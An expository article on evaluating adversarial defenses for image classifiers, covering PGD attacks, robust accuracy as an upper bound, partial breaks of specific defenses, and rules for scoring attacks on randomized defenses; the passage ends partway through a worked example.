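# Partial and stochastic breaks of randomized adversarial defenses

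## Adversarial attacks, defenses and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns photographs. For example, an image classifier that correctly labels a picture of a cat can label it a dog after changes that a person can't see. An adversarial defense is any change to the model, its training or its inputs that is meant to prevent such errors. Researchers test defenses by attacking them, and usually call a defense broken once an attack makes the defended model misclassify nearly every input.

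The label "broken" fits two kinds of result poorly. Some attacks lower a defense's accuracy substantially without bringing it to zero. Other results involve defenses that use fresh random numbers each time they classify an input, so the same picture can get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. Judging either kind of result requires knowing how an attack works and what accuracy under attack measures.

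Most of this section uses one example, a neural network that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its defense is adversarial training, in which the researchers repeatedly attacked the network during training and taught it the right labels for the altered photographs. It classifies 87.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly. A standard network with ordinary training, listed by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, classifies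 94.78% correctly, but its accuracy under attack is 0.0%.

### What the attacker may do

"Under attack" means little until someone states which attacks count. That statement is the threat model, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the CIFAR-10 network the goal is any wrong label at all (a *targeted* attack, which is harder, aims at one particular wrong label). The attacker's knowledge is complete and includes the network's architecture and every weight, an assumption that goes by the name of white-box access. The capability is a limit on each of the 3,072 numbers: the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8 of the 255 levels. Papers write this limit as 8/255, or as 0.031, because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. In symbols, for an original image $x$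 with true label $y$, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ with

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

The limit on pixel changes is meant to keep the true label the same. A cat is still plainly a cat after each pixel has changed by 8 levels. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit, but they defend it because it makes a robustness claim falsifiable. The limit also applies to critics. Someone who fools the network by changing pixels by 16 levels has learned something about the network but has not refuted a claim about changes of up to 8 levels.

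Defenses are tested with white-box access partly because of an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. The other reason is practical. In a black-box threat model, the attacker can only query the model, or attack a substitute and hope that the resulting images also fool the target, so surviving these attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found in *RobustBlack* that the success rate of one of the strongest substitute-model attacks fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defense from 2020.

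### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who has the network's weights can search for an adversarial example by optimization. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack for defenses. PGD needs a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true label.

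1. Pick a random starting image within the limit, for instance by shifting each pixel value by a random amount between −8 and +8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every number by a fixed step, say 2 levels, in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, since each number has its own separate allowance and the attacker may as well use all of them.
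4. Put back any number that has left the allowed range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2.

Take one pixel value that was originally 120. The random start puts it at 123, and if the gradient keeps pointing upward it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which projection cuts back to 128. As a formula, with $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big).$$

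The loss surface has many separate peaks, so attackers often repeat the procedure from a new random starting point. Each repetition is called a restart, and a photograph counts as an error if any restart makes the network misclassify it.

### Robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under the worst allowed change:

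$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\Big].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the label is right and 0 otherwise. The minimum runs over every allowed change $\delta$, so a photograph contributes 1 only if the network is right on all its altered versions. The expectation averages over photographs.

The average is much easier to estimate than the minimum, and a few thousand test photographs are enough for a decent estimate. With 17 possible shifts per number, a single photograph has up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions, and trying some at random is nearly useless for finding the minimum. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing the minimum exactly is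 NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice researchers use an attack to estimate it.

This substitution errs in one direction only. If PGD finds an altered photograph that the network mislabels, the minimum for that photograph is 0, and nothing can change that. If PGD finds none, the minimum may be 1, or it may be 0 at some point where the search never went. The evaluation scores the photograph as 1 in both cases. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy for those test photographs, and a better attack can only push it down. (Certificates, which are mathematical proofs of robustness, give bounds from below.) The measurements by Mądry and colleagues on their own network show the bound moving:

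| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network, limit 8/255 | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One large gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 30 steps with a different loss | 46.8% |

Each of these numbers is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. The last two attacks in the table may succeed on different photographs, so counting a photograph as lost when either one works could give a bound lower than 45.8%. Croce and Hein (2020) built their tool AutoAttack on that idea in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four different attacks and counts a photograph as lost if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of one version of the Mądry network from the published 47.04% to 44.04%.

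Three points is a small correction, and for some other defenses the first bound was far too high to be useful. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than ten points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model looked almost perfectly robust against an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, keeping 89.48% accuracy, but fell to 0.00% when the same algorithm used another loss.

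Croce and Hein traced one cause of such failures to plain arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. When the network puts nearly all its probability on the true label, every coefficient is close to zero and the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays where it is. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes none of the network's labels, yet on one defended network this was enough to bring the gradient back and lower the measured accuracy considerably. The adversarial examples had been there all along.

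AutoAttack became the standard tool of the RobustBench ranking, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it that way. Ten of the ranked CIFAR-10 models that *Auto-ART* (2026) re-examined have robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at the 8/255 perturbation limit. Even strong deterministic defenses therefore misclassify a large share of images under attack, and these accuracies are upper bounds because a stronger attack could lower them.

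A new defense may happen to disable exactly the attacks in a fixed set, so evaluations also need an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define this as an attack constructed after the defense is fully specified, with full knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined, although most of the papers proposing them already included an adaptive evaluation. One defense made the network's output jump abruptly between neighbouring images, which made the gradient useless to an attacker. The attackers instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

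### Checking a break, with and without randomness

A defender has to show that no attack works, so a single working attack is enough to refute the claim. When the defense is deterministic, such an attack is also easy to check. The attacker hands over the altered image, and anyone can confirm that no pixel value has moved by more than 8 levels, run the network once and read off the wrong label. How the attacker found the image and how many attempts failed first don't matter, because the network will mislabel it every time. Tramèr and colleagues relied on this when they offered their code or their adversarial examples to the researchers behind all thirteen defenses. All but one group, which never replied, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

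"Every time" needs a small qualification, because Croce and colleagues noticed that using different versions of the same software libraries changed a model's accuracy by up to 0.16% on 5,000 photographs, or eight photographs. This variation is inconvenient but doesn't affect the reasoning.

A randomized defense removes this easy check. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed one of the simplest. Before each classification, the defense enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a black square of 331 × 331 pixels. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and each run of the defense, or *draw*, uses one of them. The picture looks the same to a person in all of them.

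The defense's random patterns differ a great deal for an attacker. Xie and colleagues attacked one fixed pattern, with the photograph unresized and centered, using 5,000 photographs that all the undefended networks labelled correctly. A strong iterative attack reduced a standard network's accuracy to 1.1% on that pattern, but accuracy was 97.4% when the same altered photographs went through the random defense. The alterations depended on the exact position of the pixels, so a shift of a few pixels undid them.

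The result did not last. Athalye and colleagues brought the accuracy to 0.0% with expectation over transformation, an attack that averages gradients over many draws, and they did so even when they required ten wrong labels out of ten before counting a success. But not every randomized defense collapses so completely, and then the saved image is awkward evidence. It no longer has *a* label. It has a probability of getting the correct one,

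$$q(x') = \Pr_r\big[f(x', r) = y\big],$$

where $r$ stands for the random numbers of one draw. If $q(x')$ is 0.5, one person who tests the image will see the defense fail and the next may see it hold, and both have run the test properly. Whether such an image counts as a success depends on a rule that somebody has to choose. Croce and colleagues excluded randomized classifiers from RobustBench partly on this ground, since for them "even the definition of robust accuracy differs".

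Carlini and colleagues accept fresh random numbers as a legitimate secret for a defense to keep, like a key in cryptography, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector that the defense adds to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could work it out by comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones.

### Where chance enters a measurement

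Four sources of chance affect measured accuracy under attack: the choice of test images, the attack's random starts, the defense's random draws and the training seed. Only randomized defenses involve random draws, but the other three sources also affect the CIFAR-10 network.

Attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers often run them on a sample of images. Athalye and colleagues tested the large-image defenses on 1,000 random photographs, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports robustness on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, sampled once and kept fixed. Using a fixed sample makes comparisons between models fairer but does not make the sample more typical. Even the full test set is a sample of the photographs a classifier might be given.

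The choice of random starts for an attack has little effect on measured robust accuracy, at least when the model is deterministic and the attack is thorough. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on a CIFAR-10 model and measured a robust accuracy of 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Adding restarts, unlike changing the seed, can only lower the figure, because the attacker keeps the best result for each image. On a network for handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% after one run of 40-step PGD and 90.4% after twenty runs.

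To account for the defense's randomness, Croce and Hein reported the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy over five runs. The standard deviation ranged from 0.03 points for one randomized defense to 0.85 points for another, which they could test on only 1,000 images. Results for single images can vary much more, because an image that gets the right label in half of all random draws adds little to the standard deviation of an average over thousands of images.

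The training seed is the easiest of the four to forget. Mądry and colleagues independently trained a second copy of their CIFAR-10 network and ran 7-step PGD on the copy. The original network classified 64.2% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 50.0% when PGD attacked it directly. Two networks trained the same way therefore share only some of their weaknesses. A saved adversarial image demonstrates a failure of one set of trained weights, so a claim about the training method needs a new attack on each newly trained network.

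## Partial breaks and how to judge the accuracy that remains

Researchers call a break "partial" in three situations. Most often, the attack lowers a defense's accuracy, but not to zero. An attack may also defeat one version of a defense, such as the released code, while another goes untested. Or it may work for only part of the threat model, for instance only at the larger of two perturbation limits, or only for an attacker who knows a particular secret. One attack can be partial in several of these ways at once.

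### The results from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. They reported circumventing six completely and one partially. The other two kept their claimed accuracy.

| Defense | What it does | Test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0%, without adversarial training |
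| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that lie at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the picture | ImageNet | 0%, without adversarial training |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
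| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9%, without adversarial training |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the closest one that a generator can make | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked pictures | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on pictures that fooled an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

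The perturbation limits differ. Most rows use the usual 8/255, but cascade adversarial training has a limit half as large. For the input transformations and Defense-GAN, the limit applies to the root-mean-square change over the whole picture, and the table gives it as 0.005. (Local intrinsic dimensionality is also an odd member of the list, since its authors offered it as a way to study adversarial examples and not as a defense.)

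Athalye and colleagues counted PixelDefend among the six complete breaks even though it kept 9% accuracy, so "complete" evidently didn't mean zero. The two highest accuracies were Defense-GAN's 55% and adversarial training's 47%, yet they called Defense-GAN partially circumvented and considered adversarial training's claims intact. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Defense-GAN was tested on digits, which are much easier to classify than the photographs used for adversarial training, but the difference in verdict has other causes.

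### Why Defense-GAN kept 55%

Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture $G(z)$ resembling the training data. To classify a picture $x$, the defense searches for the $z$ that brings $G(z)$ closest to $x$, then gives the classifier $G(z)$ instead of $x$. The search takes many gradient steps from several random starting points. Since the generator has learned to make ordinary digits, $G(z)$ should not contain the attacker's changes.

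Athalye and colleagues first attacked the idea behind this. They looked for adversarial examples among the pictures that the generator itself can make, by solving

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)).$$

The first term keeps the new picture close to the original digit, $\ell$ gets smaller as the classifier moves toward a wrong label, and $c$ balances the two. The attack worked for every digit, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense. If the defense's search were perfect, it would return such a picture unchanged, because the generator can make that exact picture, and the classifier would then get it wrong. This is why Athalye and colleagues wrote that the principle behind the defense has 0% accuracy.

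The actual search is imperfect, so when it receives one of these pictures it returns a slightly different one, and the attack no longer works. Athalye and colleagues therefore built a second attack on the defense as implemented, using their Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) technique. The attacker runs the real search when computing the classifier's output, but computes the gradient as if the search had returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but usually still useful. The attack fooled the defense on 45% of the digits, which is where the 55% comes from.

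The 0% therefore describes an idealized defense, while the 55% is an upper bound on the robust accuracy of the actual one. Defense-GAN actually uses an imperfect search, and the first attack doesn't work on it. But the protection seems to come from an error in the search, and nobody designed that error to stop attackers. If so, a better search would make the defense weaker.

### Four yardsticks for leftover accuracy

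A leftover accuracy needs something to compare it with, and there are four obvious candidates.

Whether a partial break refutes a paper depends on what the paper claimed. Samangouei and colleagues reported that a white-box attack fooled their strongest Defense-GAN model on fewer than 5% of digits, so an attack success rate of 45% refutes their claim. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for adversarial training, which is consistent with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported.

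Comparing a defense with an undefended model shows whether the defense does anything at all. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, this is a very low bar because attacks reduce a standard network's accuracy to 0%. The comparison is more informative when researchers measure how large a change the attacker needs. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a defense that compresses images of digits with a Fourier-type transform, with a claimed accuracy of over 75% when an attacker may change 55 pixels. Their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels. Earlier work had needed 15 on an undefended model, so the defense had added no measurable robustness.

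Adversarial training alone is the more demanding comparison, and usually the relevant one for a new defense, since that much robustness is already available to anyone. The comparison matters most when a defense includes adversarial training. For example, Athalye and colleagues found that putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust. An evaluation of only the combination would find respectable accuracy under attack, even though none of it was due to PixelDefend.

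Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because the dataset has ten equally common classes. This is a useful baseline even though an attacker who fully controls a classifier pushes its accuracy to 0%. A program that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of the test images, and no change to an image can make it do worse, so its robust accuracy is exactly 10%. A defense that scores lower under attack, like PixelDefend with its 9%, is less robust than that program.

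These comparisons can disagree. The cascade adversarial training paper claimed 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, and the claim survived because Athalye and colleagues couldn't get meaningfully below that. But 16% is only a little better than chance, and ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at the same limit. The paper accurately reported a weak defense, so I don't read "not broken" in the 2018 table as a recommendation.

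### Thermometer encoding with adversarial training

The yardsticks matter most for thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues proposed the encoding to disrupt the nearly linear way neural networks respond to small changes, which they thought made the networks vulnerable. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit for the encoding alone, and 80% when they added adversarial training.

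The encoding jumps from one row to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Buckman and colleagues designed their own attack for the encoded inputs and used it for both testing and training. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, which replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and from 80% to 30% for the version with adversarial training.

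The remaining 30% accuracy is about 17 points lower than the 47% that the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps with adversarial training and no encoding, though it is far above the 0% of an undefended network and three times chance. Athalye and colleagues attribute the gap to the attack used in training, which was too weak to prepare the network for a strong one. The encoding didn't help in the form originally proposed, but this explanation leaves open whether it would do harm if the training used BPDA.

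The original results already contained a sign that the white-box attack was too weak. It left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different, adversarially trained network lowered it to 67%. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without access can do, so the white-box accuracy should have been no higher than 67%.

The example also shows that whether a break counts as complete depends on which version of the defense is listed. Athalye and colleagues list thermometer encoding at 0% accuracy because they evaluate the new component on its own. If they had listed the combination, the same attack would have appeared as a partial break, with 30% accuracy remaining.

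### Leftover accuracy after stronger attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that driving accuracy to 0% was not their goal. They wanted to show that a stronger attack could lower the published numbers. For most of their thirteen defenses, though, they ended up at the accuracy of a baseline model without the defense. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, at a limit of about 8/255:

| Defense | Before the new attack | After |
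|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy loss in training | 24% | under 0.5% |
| An ensemble based on error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |

The second row is a more extreme version of the thermometer result, since adversarial training alone would have kept more than 40% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues list this as a recurring theme and identify it in three of the thirteen defenses.

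In the last two rows, accuracy fell in stages. Against the replacement loss, Tramèr and colleagues first divided the network's scores by a large constant, which lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then wrote a loss that aimed directly at the points the network uses to represent each class, and accuracy fell below 0.5%. Removing some numerically unstable steps lowered the error-correcting ensemble's accuracy from 57% to just under 20%. They then aimed at each of the nine wrong labels in turn, repeated every attempt from five random starts, and accepted a success at any step of the search instead of only at the end, which lowered accuracy below 5%. Anyone who stopped at 18% or 20% would have published a partial break, and the remaining accuracy would have been due to stopping early.

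This is a good reason to suspect the accuracy that remains when attacks on a defense have only just begun, but not to expect every defense's accuracy to fall to zero. Researchers have attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues since 2017, and AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of one version by three percentage points.

Randomness can also leave a defense with some accuracy after an attack. One of the thirteen defenses classifies digits with a generative model that samples random numbers for every prediction. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples that fooled it about 90% of the time. But the model also misclassified unaltered digits about 10% of the time, so its answers were noisy. When the researchers fixed the random numbers, which didn't change the model's accuracy, the attack succeeded on every digit, so the earlier failures came from noise rather than robustness.

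### The honeypot defense and its versions

When researchers change a defense after an attack, the percentages matter less than which version each attack targeted. The honeypot defense is the best-documented example. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) proposed planting deliberate weaknesses, or trapdoors, in a network during training. A trapdoor is a pixel pattern that makes the network give a particular wrong label. An attacker's gradient search should find the trapdoor before a natural weakness. The resulting image then activates the network's neurons in nearly the same way as the trapdoor, so a detector that compares activations with this "signature" can reject it.

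Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial picture a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The defenders reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against all earlier attacks.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46 by searching for images that were both misclassified and unlike the signature. The defenders had tried the same formulation without success, and Carlini couldn't explain why it had failed for them. A second attack alternated between the two goals. While the image was misclassified, each step made it less suspicious. Whenever it was classified correctly again, the next step pushed it back toward misclassification, in a direction chosen not to change the detector's score. This attack lowered the AUC to 0.02. All of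 the work took two and a half hours, including reading the code.

The break was partial only because it applied to the baseline version. Shan and colleagues had worked with Carlini on the attacks and amended their paper before publication. The detector could now compare a changing random subset of neurons, and each label could have several trapdoors. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded almost 90% of the time against the baseline, but only about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. The success rate of a second attack, which had to estimate the signature, fell to just below 40% when the defenders also added trapdoors. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary. Carlini did not test the changes and left open whether they were robust.

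*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) attacked honeypots again. Carlini was a co-author, and the method develops the alternating steps from 2020. On CIFAR-10, practically every attack succeeded when the detector was set to wrongly reject 5% of ordinary pictures. Even when it was set to reject half of all ordinary pictures, which would make it useless in practice, it stopped only 8% of attacks. The defenders confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detector.

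It is harder to tell whether this settled the question Carlini had left open. Bryniarski and colleagues call the defense previously unbroken, which fits only the amended version, and they describe the random choice of neurons as part of it. However, they don't say what share of neurons the detector used, and using 5% had made the difference for Shan and colleagues. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the pretrained model that the defenders had published. In Shan's released code for *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, the random choice of neurons is an optional setting that the standard test command leaves off. Bryniarski and colleagues also mention five squares per label, which could be mistaken for five trapdoors, but in the original paper five squares make up a single trapdoor.

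The 2021 attack broke the published CIFAR-10 model, probably with some randomization switched on. It didn't demonstrably break the strongest amended version, which used 5% of the neurons and several trapdoors per label. I would not put much hope in that version, because it let about 40% of attacks through in its developers' own tests, which used only digits.

The same paper contains a plainer example of an untested variant in its attack on a detector that looks for unnatural relations between neighbouring pixels, a technique borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images. The detector has two versions, one with a simple way to measure those relations and one with a more complex way. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked only the simple version, after replacing its original classifier with a small neural network, and succeeded 98.8% of the time. They argue, plausibly but without testing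 it, that the complex measurements rest on the same principle and add little.

### Breaks that cover part of the threat model

An attack can also break a defense completely at one perturbation limit and only partially at another. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a detector called Dense Layer Analysis at two limits, again allowing 5% false alarms. At 8/255, they succeeded every time. At 0.01, about a third of that limit, their better attack succeeded 83% of the time, while the original evaluation had found at most 13%. Anyone quoting the 100% success rate should also give the limit.

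A threat model can also be split by what the attacker knows. Carlini attributes two claims to the honeypot defense, one for attackers who know the trapdoor's signature and one for those who don't. The 2020 attack covered both, because an attacker can estimate the signature by making many adversarial examples and averaging the neuron activity they cause. Athalye and colleagues were less thorough with image quilting, an input transformation that rebuilds a picture from small patches of other pictures. They broke it with full knowledge of the process, and repeated the original paper's suggestion that it might be stronger against an attacker who lacks some of the details.

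A successful attack on one part of a claim leaves a narrower claim, about smaller changes or less informed attackers, which nobody has tested yet. Defenders can't narrow the claim however they like. For example, Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defense doesn't become more robust when attacks on it take ten seconds instead of one.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

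A recent dispute involves remaining accuracy, an untested version and the perturbation limit. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a randomized defense that takes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions as input. It predicts at many of the network's layers and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which keeps any single overconfident layer from deciding the outcome. One argument for the defense was that attacks on it produce changes that people can recognize. For example, when an attacker pushes a picture toward "cat", something like a cat appears.

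Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defense with the released code. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They suspected that CrossMax was hiding the gradient, so they replaced it with a plain average and attacked this easier model, averaging over the defense's random draws. They then used the results as starting points for an attack on the real defense, repeated this last stage several times, and checked the successes with fresh random numbers. The first version of their paper reported that accuracy fell to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

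Those numbers were wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that each repetition of the attack measured the 8-level limit from the previous repetition's output instead of the original picture. When Fort reran the code, the change reached nearly 16 levels after two repetitions and about 31 after four. It could have reached 160 after twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, their attack leaves 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. They also changed the paper's title, which had called the defense "not robust", to the milder *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

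The correction turned a near-total break into a partial one, but the original claim still doesn't hold. On CIFAR-10, the remaining 11% accuracy is far below that of adversarial training alone. With only 100 test images, it also can't be distinguished from the 10% expected from always guessing the same class. On CIFAR-100, the remaining 14% is well above the 1% expected by chance, so something in the defense does seem to resist this attack, although a better attack might eliminate that resistance.

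Fort replied in part that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a demonstration model. They had themselves noted that the larger models in the original paper weren't public. Fort attacked a stronger model within the proper limit and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than 14%, but it is an upper bound from a single evaluation by the defense's own author. If the true figure is near 20%, the stronger model has also lost more than half of the 48%.

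The other part of the reply questions whether all the attacks counted as successful really fooled the model. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures, a house that the model now called a road and a sea that it called a mountain. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model. If a change of 8 levels makes people see a road instead of a house too, the model has made no mistake, and counting one makes the remaining accuracy too low. Tramèr and colleagues applied the same reasoning in the other direction when they doubted the claim about 55 changed pixels, since changing 25 is enough to alter how people read a digit. The objection is reasonable in principle, but two pictures and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. A fair test would show people a random sample of the successful attacks, with the unaltered pictures as a control,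 and let them choose from all hundred classes.

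## What it means to fool a classifier that answers at random

Let $p$ be the chance that one draw of a randomized defense misclassifies an attacked image. For a deterministic classifier, $p$ is always 0 or 1, and every sensible rule for counting successes gives the same accuracy. When $p$ is between 0 and 1, the same set of images can count as a failed attack or a near-total break, depending on the rule.

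Attacked pictures often fool a randomized classifier only some of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, attacked three versions of diffusion purification, a defense that adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model before classifying. They ran each attacked picture through the defense ten times, and between a third and nearly half of the pictures fooled it in some runs but not in others.

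### Five rules for counting a success

*Single-draw accuracy* is the average of $1-p$ over the attacked images. It applies when the defense runs once on each input and the attacker gets one try.

Athalye and colleagues applied a stricter test, the *10-of-10 rule*, to two of the defenses they broke in 2018. Under this rule, an attack succeeds only if the defense misclassifies the image ten times out of ten. If each draw misclassifies an image with probability $p$, all $n$ draws do so with probability $p^n$, so accuracy is the average of $1-p^n$ over the images. The rule suits an attacker who needs every answer to be wrong, perhaps because the same picture has to get past ten separate copies of a filter. It also guards against counting lucky successes. Under this rule, accuracy was still 0.0% for random resizing and padding, but it rose from 0% to "below 10%" for stochastic activation pruning.

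*Any-of-n accuracy* counts an image as broken if the classifier gets it wrong at least once in $n$ draws. An image with error probability $p$ per draw survives with probability $(1-p)^n$, and accuracy is the average of this probability over the images. The rule suits cases where an attacker can submit the same image $n$ times and needs only one wrong answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that checks faces at the door and allows five attempts.

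*Majority-vote accuracy* is the accuracy of a defender who runs many draws on each input and outputs the most common label. With enough draws, the vote is practically certain, so each image is either right or wrong. The correct label always wins if the error probability $p$ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the result depends on how the errors are spread over the wrong labels. Suppose a picture of a cat has $p = 0.6$. If every error is "dog", then dog wins by 60% to 40%. If the errors split evenly between "dog" and "deer", each gets 30% and cat wins. With ten classes, the correct label can in principle win with little more than 10% of the draws.

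The last rule comes from Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*. Their defense changes a picture in 1,500 small steps, each of which adds some noise and moves the picture toward what a generative model considers probable. An ordinary classifier then scores the result. Hill and colleagues define the defended classifier by its *expected outputs*,

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[s(x, r)\big],$$

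where $s(x,r)$ is the list of class scores from one draw. The label is the class with the highest average score. $F$ is deterministic, since the average over all possible random numbers doesn't depend on any particular ones. Nobody can compute it exactly, but averaging over enough draws comes as close as one likes.

Averaging scores can give a different result from voting, because voting doesn't account for the size of each lead. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog. In six draws out of ten the cat score is 2 points ahead, and in the other four it is 4 points behind. Cat wins the vote by six to four, but dog is 0.4 points ahead on average, so $F$ outputs "dog". If the defender converts the scores to probabilities before averaging, which Hill and colleagues mention as another option, cat wins with 54%. The value of $p$ is 0.4 under all three methods, so $p$ alone doesn't determine whether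 an attack on $F$ has succeeded.

| Rule | Chance that an attacked image counts as correctly classified | What it models |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | $1-p$ | One draw per input, one attempt |
| Wrong in all $n$ draws | $1-p^n$ | An attacker who needs $n$ wrong answers out of $n$ |
| Wrong in any of $n$ draws | $(1-p)^n$ | An attacker with $n$ attempts who needs one wrong answer |
| Majority vote, many draws | 1 if the correct label is the most common, otherwise 0 | A defender who lets many draws vote |
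| Expected outputs | 1 if the correct class has the highest average score, otherwise 0 | A defender who averages the scores of many draws |

For every image, $(1-p)^n \le 1-p \le 1-p^n$, so any-of-n accuracy is never higher than single-draw accuracy, which is never higher than accuracy under the all-wrong rule. Majority-vote accuracy can be higher or lower than single-draw accuracy.

### Two images under the different rules

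Suppose a test set has only two attacked images, one with $p = 0.3$ and the other with $p = 0.6$, and all errors on the second image give the same wrong label.

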